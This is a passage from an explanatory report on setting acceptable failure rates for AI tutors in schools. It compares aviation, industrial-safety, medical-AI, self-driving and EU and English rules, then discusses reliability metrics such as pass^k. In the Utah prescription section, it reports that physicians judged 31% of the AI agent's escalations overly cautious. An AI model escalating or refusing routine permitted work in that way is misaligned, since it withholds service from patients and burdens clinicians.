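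The essay's numbers are also less reliable than they appear. Its main worked example is a tutor that teaches drug-dose calculations with 87% accuracy, which is below the essay's own standard for drug doses. The example also assumes that accuracy and use are independent, which the essay's notes call "almost certainly wrong" because students who notice errors may stop using the tutor.

No published numerical threshold appears to exist for letting an AI agent teach schoolchildren unsupervised. The closest figures are Rowe and Schuwirth's, from a working essay about adults in professional training. A supplier who claims to meet "the accepted standard" for AI tutors should have to identify who accepted that standard.

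### A fixed ceiling for severe failures

A school that cannot put a monetary cost on a failure or accept the rate at which humans fail can set a maximum failure rate instead. It divides the number of failures it could bear to explain to parents by the number of opportunities for failure in the same period. If it would accept one missed disclosure in ten years and expects 20 disclosures a year, the maximum is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Regulators in other industries set similar limits for catastrophic failures.

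The main reason for a ceiling is that some losses are hard to price, although governments do price them. In *The economic and social cost of contact child sexual abuse* (2021), the Home Office estimated the cost for everyone who suffered such abuse in England and Wales in one year at £10.1 billion or more, including non-financial harm. Such an estimate can help a ministry decide how much to spend on prevention. It is much less useful for setting L, because it measures the harm of the abuse, and a school would need to know the extra harm that results when a tutor misses one child's message.

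A better estimate would still not settle who should bear the loss. If a school stops reviewing messages, it saves £125,000, while the loss falls on a child whose message nobody reads. Adding the two together assumes that the school's saving can make up for her loss, which she would be unlikely to accept.

Economists fairly reply that refusing to name a price doesn't remove the trade-off. The £125,000 could pay for a counsellor, who might hear about more abuse in a year than reviewers would ever find in algebra chats. A ceiling on one kind of failure can draw money away from a better way of protecting the same children. Before the school pays for review to meet a ceiling, it should ask what else the money could do and look for cheaper ways to meet the ceiling, such as sending staff every message that mentions home or fear.

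A limit on the failure rate can also block an improvement. If the present staff miss 4 disclosures out of 20 and the tutor would miss 1, a limit of 1 in 200 rules out the safer option. This objection is strong where someone has measured both rates on the same cases. But for safeguarding, hardly any school could produce the figure for its staff. The tutor also doesn't have to replace them, so a teacher may still hear a disclosure that the tutor misses.

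The limit is a judgement, and critics may also ask why it is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100. Ofqual found it difficult to set such a limit even with millions of marking records. Rhead and colleagues tried four ways of flagging papers with unacceptable marking, all relative to other papers in the same subject, and these methods flagged between 3.3% and 26.5% of papers. They recommended none of the four, said that one benchmark for all subjects would be too blunt, and advised taking public acceptability into account. A school can at least choose its limit openly, before it sees the supplier's results.

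Nothing obliges a school to use the same method throughout. For the example tutor, it might settle on something like this:

| Class of failure | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Expected cost | 0.6% of messages |
| Poor teaching | Comparison with people | No larger a share of sessions than in human tutors' transcripts |
| Wrong consequential decision | Comparison with people | No more than teachers get wrong on the same cases |
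| Safeguarding failure | Fixed ceiling | 0.5% of disclosures |
| Action outside permissions | Fixed ceiling | 1 in 50,000 sessions, or one a year |

The two comparisons require the school to collect human results first, which takes some weeks of teachers' time. Without these results, the school has no threshold for those classes and no basis for leaving them unsupervised.

### One model in many schools

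These thresholds describe one school, but the same model may teach in thousands. Suppose 1,000 schools each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about ten schools have one in a typical year, and rarely more than about 16. If one hidden fault in a shared model causes all the failures, then no school has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 schools have one in the remaining year.

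Both cases average ten failures a year, so the cost formula gives them the same threshold, but the consequences differ greatly. Local services can support ten schools that have each missed a child in danger, or reteach a topic in ten year groups, but they could not do either for a thousand at once. A long clean record is also less reassuring when failures are correlated, because a thousand schools without an incident may amount to only one piece of evidence.

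Human teachers share textbooks and training colleges, so their errors are somewhat correlated. But they still differ enough that a student who learns a false rule from one teacher will probably meet another who doesn't believe it. If the same AI tutor teaches her for five years, she may not meet such a teacher in that time.

A fix can spread as widely as a fault, since a company can update every classroom at once, as Alpha's Carl Hendrick points out. This may outweigh the risk for faults that show up quickly, so a lot depends on how long a fault stays hidden. If 1,000 schools pool their reports, a fault that each would notice once in ten years will be reported about twice a week. Without pooling, each school may go years before noticing the fault, and in the meantime an update can introduce a new one everywhere.

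An authority that buys for many schools needs a stricter limit than any one of them would set for itself. Even a limit of one missed disclosure per school per decade would allow 100 a year across 1,000 schools. Buying from two suppliers reduces the risk of a shared failure only if their products run on different underlying models.

### Teaching that should not be delegated at any error rate

Some critics would reject setting a tolerable failure rate at all, because they think an error rate is meaningless for parts of teaching. Punya Mishra argues along these lines in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), published by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. He writes that a tireless AI tutor would be an obvious improvement if learning were the transfer of information. He recalls Mrs Sehgal, his fourth-grade science teacher in New Delhi, who noticed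 his interest and took the trouble to tell his mother. From then on, he could see himself as a scientist.

Mishra's article does not propose a ban, but a reader could easily use it to argue for one. No one would have recorded a failure if Mrs Sehgal had said nothing that day. An AI tutor could explain every topic correctly for a year, meet all five thresholds in the table, and never do what she did. Lowering its error rate from 1% to 0.1% would not make it any more likely to do so.

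One reply is that the school can divide the work, so that the tutor handles practice on brackets and the teacher has more time to notice people. That is a good plan if the teacher really gets the time. But teachers often notice things while explaining brackets, and a school that moves all the explaining to a tutor may lose some of the noticing. The other reply is that many children never had a Mrs Sehgal. Their choice may be between a tutor that explains well and a series of substitute teachers, and it seems harsh to deny them the tutor for the sake of a relationship the school isn't offering.

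A narrower version of the argument, about who has to answer for a decision, survives both replies. Rowe and Schuwirth observe that a student can ask a teacher to justify a claim, and the teacher must defend it or take it back, while a language model has no reputation to lose. This hardly matters when an AI tutor explains brackets, since anyone can check the algebra, but it matters a great deal when a school makes a student repeat a year or decides whether to contact social services about her family. Even if an AI tutor made these decisions more accurately than the staff, the family would be entitled to hear the reasons from a person who had weighed them and could change the outcome.

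A school that accepts this should stop the tutor from making such decisions before it calculates any threshold. The tutor can still gather the evidence and suggest an answer, but a named member of staff should decide, so that a father who asks why his daughter is repeating the year can talk to the person responsible.

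## What regulators already require

Some regulators already limit how often a machine may fail when no person checks it. Aviation and industrial safety have numerical limits for dangerous failures, and an AI eye test had to reach pass marks set before its trial. The main rules on AI in schools set no acceptable error rate and deal mostly with what the software is for and who is in charge of it.

### Aviation

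The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". Its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limits are looser for less severe failures.

| Severity | Typical effect on people on board | Highest average probability per flight hour |
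|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Aviation limits how often each kind of failure may occur per flight hour, and it bases those limits on its own accident record. When engineers first set them, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all systems together should therefore cause less than one accident in ten million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total,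 or one in a billion hours.

The FAA calls its numerical thresholds guidelines and says that meeting them is some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough for approval. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely the failure is. The designer has to assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. Manufacturers must also eliminate significant hidden faults as far as is practical, because a backup that has failed unnoticed cannot take over when the main system fails.

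The billion-hour figure works best for parts that wear out. Engineers can test a thousand pumps, measure how often they fail and calculate the chance that two fail on the same flight. But a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. For complex electronics and software, the FAA therefore relies on "development assurance", which means checking how the manufacturer wrote the requirements, built the system and tested it. A supplier that promises "aviation-grade" reliability for an AI tutor should be able to show a record of these checks, not just a reliability percentage.

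Liability is fairly clear. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed sum, without proof of fault. Families and airlines can also sue the manufacturer.

### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems, such as one that automatically closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. It grades these systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The IEC's published contents list for the standard shows two tables of targets, one for safety functions needed no more than once a year and one for functions needed more often or all the time.

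PR electronics, an instrument manufacturer, reproduces the bands from IEC 61511, the companion standard for the process industry, which uses the same values.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
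| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The second column applies to the example school's safeguarding ceiling because students make 20 disclosures a year. The ceiling is one missed disclosure in 200, which at that rate means one in ten years, or about one in 88,000 hours. That falls just short of SIL 1, the lowest level. Reading the first column by mistake would give SIL 2. Nobody certifies algebra tutors to this standard, but a supplier that uses its terms should say which column it means.

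The benchmark here is the level of risk that the plant's operator chooses to tolerate. Suppose dangerous pressure would build up once every ten years, and the operator will accept one explosion every 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. The SIL therefore describes how much the plant depends on the valve, so the same valve could be good enough in one plant but not in another.

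As in aviation, the numbers apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. The standard's software part, last revised in 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The prescribed methods would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody specified its behaviour line by line.

The operator stays responsible to its workers and neighbours after certification, and liability does not move to the body that issued the certificate. The operator can use the certificate as evidence that it took care, and it may have a claim against the manufacturer if the equipment was defective.

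### An eye test with pass marks

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save a patient's sight. The photographs are taken at an ordinary doctor's surgery. IDx-DR decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, and no doctor interprets the pictures first.

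Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices and set two pass marks in advance. The system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy (sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (specificity). It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

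A sensitivity of 87.2% means the system missed about one sick patient in eight. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure might be slightly below the pass mark. This error rate is easier to accept in a machine that works alone because many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye examination they need, and a patient whom the system clears is supposed to come back within a year. A false negative therefore does the most harm to a patient who trusts the result and doesn't return.

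The software's results were compared with those of specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who graded each patient from wider and more detailed images than the software received, without seeing its answer. This meant the company couldn't dispute afterwards which patients were sick. A tutoring company that grades its own AI tutor's explanations lacks this protection against wishful thinking.

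The approval was also narrow, covering only adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, one type of camera and one question with two possible answers. The software was locked, so it did not keep learning from patients after the trial, and the company could not freely replace it with different software under the same name. The company carries malpractice insurance and has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when a practice uses it as directed. The doctor is still responsible for the next steps, such as making the referral.

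### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI agent with a broader task and looser conditions. The agent, made by Doctronic, asks patients about their medicine, side effects, other drugs and recent health. It then decides whether to renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite its title. It lasts 12 months, and the state can extend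 it once, for up to 12 more.

Physicians review less of the agent's work as it treats more patients. Utah has since approved a similar scheme for Nolla Health, whose app scans a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels for acne (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
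| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Published accounts of Doctronic's schedule differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would cover many more than 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the contract requires a physician to look at every decision. The state can amend the plan in writing, so one of these versions may be more recent. Anyone judging such a scheme should ask for the signed terms and any amendments.

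The contract lists several things to measure, including how often the agent approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The first phase ends after 250 patients, regardless of how often physicians have agreed with the agent. Utah can demand a plan to fix problems, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But an official has to decide to use those powers, whereas IDx-DR would have failed its trial automatically at 84%.

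Two of the state's newer pilots close part of this gap. HealthDay reports that August AI, which also renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises, need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that August AI may serve only stable adults on maintenance medicines.

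Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after the partnership began. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state had published results for the first five months:

- The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.
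- The agent passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious.

The 97% figure is higher than it should be. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The first physician questioned about six or seven renewals per 100 requests, and about two were still in doubt after the second review. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases on the information that the agent had collected. If the agent didn't ask about a new medicine, they could easily have missed it too. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

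None of these figures counts patients who came to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk". This is encouraging, but a clinician still had to authorise every renewal at that stage, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the clinicians' checks as well as the agent's performance. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

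Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Renewing blood-pressure tablets is probably easier than diagnosing a new patient, but it has its own difficulties, such as noticing when a patient no longer needs the tablets.

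In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the program immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorer treatment for months or years, and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply a day later, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the program but removed two drugs from the list. It also set up a working group with the board, and Nolla met with the board before receiving approval. A physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

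Doctronic's contract separates professional discipline from liability to patients. The state licensing division will not discipline Doctronic for renewals that the contract allows, or a clinician whose only role is to be named on them. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that this protection lasts only while the company keeps to the contract. Patients keep every legal remedy they had against the company, which must also cover any claims against the state offices involved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. An injured patient would therefore know to sue the company, although the clinician named on the prescription may never have seen the case.

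### Cars without a driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a qualitative standard. It requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Many drivers are neither careful nor competent, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still not meet the standard.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing cars, lorries and buses. The limit is indicative, and manufacturers can propose and defend other criteria. The United States has no federal minimum standard for how well an automated car must drive. States decide whether to allow such cars on their roads, and California asks companies for proof that they could pay $5 million in damages.

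Comparing AI with people is easier in driving than in most fields because crashes are recorded. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, than human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but the paper was peer-reviewed and the company must report its crashes to the federal government.

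These are large differences, but the estimate for serious injuries is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99% fewer. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few to compare fatality rates. The study counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. Its human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That benchmark is right for judging whether the taxis make these roads safer, but the British Act sets a stricter standard.

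In Britain, a self-driving vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software before being paid. The company behind an authorised system is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the driving while the system is in control.

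### The EU AI Act in schools

The EU AI Act regulates AI by its intended use. Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk, and four of them are in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they attend;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can have access to;
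- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests.

The obligations for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, so a school that buys an AI tutor this autumn will go more than a year without their protection.

A tutor that only explains material is probably not on the high-risk list. If a student asks why multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, and the software answers without assessing her, it hasn't evaluated a learning outcome. The company would mainly have to make sure she knows she is talking to an AI. A tutor could therefore teach incorrect algebra, the most common failure in the example school, all year without being classified as high-risk.

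Most tutors, however, do more than explain. The tutor in the earlier example reads the student's reply, chooses her next problem and decides when she has finished the unit, which looks very much like using learning outcomes to steer learning. A supplier might argue that checking one exercise is too minor to count as evaluating an outcome, or rely on an exemption for narrow tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and an adaptive tutor may well do that by keeping a running record of a student's strengths and weaknesses. A school should ask the supplier for the system's classification in writing, with reasons, well before the deadline.

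Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The school must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

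Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an adult does not have to approve every message. It requires two people to check a result only for certain kinds of biometric identification. A teacher who can see a dashboard, investigate odd results and reverse a decision to hold a student back could be enough. A guide who keeps order in the room but cannot see what the tutor is doing would have trouble meeting the requirement.

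Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define it. The supplier must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. From December 2027, a school can therefore expect an accuracy figure for any AI tutor classed as high-risk, but it will have to decide whether that figure is good enough.

### British standards and American state laws

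England's Department for Education sets out what it expects of AI products for schools in *Generative AI: product safety standards*, which it updated in January 2026. The earlier version covered filtering harmful content, monitoring use, security, privacy and testing. The update added standards on mental health, manipulation, and students' cognitive, emotional and social development.

The additions address teaching more directly than anything in the EU Act. Under them, a product should lead students towards an answer with hints and not give full solutions by default. It should also recognise signs of distress, direct the student to human help, and avoid flattery or other tricks that keep her chatting. These expectations closely match the "poor teaching" and "safeguarding" classes in the example school's list.

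The standards set no limit on how often a product may fail at any of this. A supplier could claim the feature for a tutor that detects distress in 99 cases out of 100 or for one that detects it in 60. The standards are also guidance, so a supplier that ignores them does not automatically break the law. However, an English school has its own legal duty to keep children safe and would find such a product hard to defend. The school can ask the supplier for a failure rate under each standard.

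American laws that require a human instructor mostly concern colleges. California passed a law in 2024 requiring the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. In 2025, Illinois barred its community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member. Both laws allow instructors to use AI in their teaching.

Neither law specifies how much of the teaching the person must do. An instructor of record who sets the syllabus and leaves conversations with students to software might satisfy the wording, especially in California. The laws ensure that a student has someone to complain to, but they don't make it more likely that a person will notice a false explanation.

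For younger children, the main requirements come from older rules on teacher licensing. States generally require public school teachers to hold a licence, with exceptions for some charter schools, and many exempt private schools. This helps explain why Alpha can employ guides without education training at its private campuses but has to persuade a state board when it applies to open charter schools. Legislators wrote the licensing rules to govern who may teach, long before they had to consider whether a lesson needs a teacher.

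None of these education rules in the EU, England or the two states sets a maximum error rate, and a supplier can comply with all of them without measuring an error rate.

### What carries over to teaching

The severity table is the easiest part to apply to AI agents. The FAA allows minor failures to be about a million times as frequent as catastrophic ones, and it set those limits before any manufacturer submitted a design. The example school's separate thresholds follow the same approach. The FAA's numbers should not be used outside aviation, because they come from accident records and from assumptions about how many things can go wrong on an aircraft.

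The rule against single failures is just as useful, and a school can apply it without any statistics. If a student writes that she is afraid to go home and the tutor fails to react, an adult should still see the message. A separate filter could send such messages to the safeguarding lead, and the student should also know a person she can talk to. The filter has to be separate from the tutor's language model, since a second copy of the same model may well misread the same sentence.

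The school, or an authority buying for many schools, can model its test of the tutor on IDx-DR's trial. It can set the pass mark in advance, have independent teachers judge the transcripts, and approve only the version tested, for the age group tested. This method works better for algebra, where the judges will nearly always agree, than for deciding whether a hint came too early. Eye specialists who disagree about a photograph have an agreed scale for settling it, but no such scale exists for judging whether an explanation is good.

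The comparison with human drivers is harder to copy in teaching. A crash happens at a known time, damages something and usually leads to a report, so researchers can count crashes by human drivers as well as by machines. Waymo's researchers could start from police records. A bad explanation leaves no such record, so the school has to record its teachers' failures itself.

Liability rules are the hardest to apply to teaching. The other regimes assume that a serious failure produces an injured person with a claim. American courts have generally refused such claims for bad teaching since *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), in which a young man had finished high school reading at about the level of a ten-year-old. The court saw no workable standard of care for teaching and feared a flood of lawsuits. English law is slightly more open. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the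 House of Lords allowed a claim over a psychologist's failure to diagnose a pupil's dyslexia. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate only for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate a pupil simply for being taught false algebra for a year.

A supplier may therefore not be legally liable for a tutor that teaches badly unless the school's contract makes it so. The contract could require the supplier to report faults it discovers at other schools, pay for reteaching when a fault affects a whole year group, and refund the fee if the measured failure rate exceeds the threshold. A supplier that trusts its own figures should expect these terms to cost it little.

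## Measuring whether an agent does the same task reliably every time

A school can hold a supplier to a failure rate only if it can measure that rate. It might ask the tutor 100 questions once each and count the wrong answers. This estimates the tutor's average failure rate, but the school can't use the count to distinguish Tutor A, which always fails on inequalities, from Tutor B, which fails at random. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the tutor may get a question right in the test and wrong for a third of the students who ask it. The school has to ask each question several times to detect this.

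### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). A supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

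pass@k suits work where something reliable checks the output. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. A student gets one explanation and has no test to run on it. If thirty students ask the tutor the same question, the school wants thirty correct explanations, so it should care about pass^30.

A task's estimated pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k test runs that contain only successes. If the agent succeeded in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

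The best-known example is τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to follow company rules while it changes orders and bookings. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded at 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but when it attempted each task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on only about 25% of them.

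If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, pass^8 would be 0.61 to the power of 8, or 1.9%. If GPT-4o had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the others, pass^8 would be 61%. The actual pass^8 is between these figures, so the failures were concentrated on certain tasks, but GPT-4o still solved many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. An agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the rest about 48% of the time would fit this result.

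With that mix, a company could divide the work as a school could with Tutor A, giving the agent the quarter of tasks it does reliably and a person the rest. To do this, the company needs results for each task, and it must be able to recognise the reliable tasks before the agent starts. It could do so if they fell into a category such as "returns of a single item". If the reliable tasks have nothing in common that a person can see, the company can't tell which tasks to give the agent, and the agent is hardly more useful than one that fails at random.

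Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but the gap has not closed everywhere. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 scores for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 52%, and most models below the leading group scored under 20%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers and benefits from such results, so the figures deserve some caution.

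### How the Princeton study tested agents

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is the most complete attempt to measure more than an agent's average success. They split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
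| | Choice of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action about equally often |
| | Order of actions | Runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data arrive in a different format |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the instruction is reworded |
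| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen |

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. It drew on more than 500 benchmark runs, according to *RFC AI Agent Security*, a Princeton University policy submission by the same group. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

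The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found faults in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. The remaining variation came from the computing itself, for example from rounding differences when a server is busy. A commercial tutor may well run at a higher temperature, so it could be less consistent than the agents tested here.

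To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction that kept its meaning but contained typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. They also made tool calls fail 20% of the time and changed the names and formats of data. A robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the task scores 0.9.

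### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the question of whether an agent does the same task reliably, and the preprint got its formula wrong. The idea was to take how much a task's results varied, divide by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtract the answer from 1. For pass/fail results with K runs and success rate p, the sample variance is

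K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p)

and the largest variance is p(1 − p). The ratio is therefore K/(K − 1) whatever the success rate, or 1.25 with five runs. Any task with mixed results got 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to 0, while a task on which all runs agreed got 1. Averaged over tasks, the preprint's score was simply the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

The published results fit this. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks, and the university's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* gives 0.423, or 11 of 26.

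Four readers noticed the mistake, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, and the final version averages (2p − 1)² instead.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Figures from the two versions are not comparable, and the newer version gives better figures for the same behaviour. The old score is still useful if it is labelled correctly, because a result such as "all five runs agreed on 14 of 26 tasks" is easy to explain to a head teacher.

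The new score, C, is easier to understand when converted into the share of pairs of runs that disagree. With five runs, that share is 1.25 × (1 − C)/2. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports an outcome consistency of 0.795 for that model on the airline tasks, so about 13% of pairs disagreed, meaning that two passengers with the same request would have got different results roughly one time in eight.

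Neither version of the score rewards correct answers. In Princeton University's tests, Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, solved 20.5% of the airline tasks but still scored 0.761 for outcome consistency, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. GPT-5.2 had a similar consistency score and solved 60.3%. The researchers designed the score this way to separate reliability from capability. A school should read it alongside accuracy, or use pass^k, which counts only successes.

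Consistency in the choice and order of actions matters less for a tutor. A student who didn't follow the first explanation of brackets needs a different one. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some uses call for variety and suggest leaving out these consistency measures in those cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings match how often the agent is right. The tasks go into groups with similar confidence, and

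calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

where n is the number of tasks in a group and N the total. Suppose a tutor is 90% confident in 60 explanations, of which 54 are correct, and 70% confident in 40, of which 20 are correct. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so its calibration is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. Each success is paired with each failure, and the score is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. If a tutor gives three correct answers with confidences of 95, 90 and 70, and two wrong answers with confidences of 80 and 60, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs. The score is therefore 0.83. Confidences assigned at random would score about 0.5.

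An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. A tutor that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a teacher decide which explanations to check. Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration for deciding which cases to pass to a person.

The Brier score combines them. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The study uses only this score to measure predictability.

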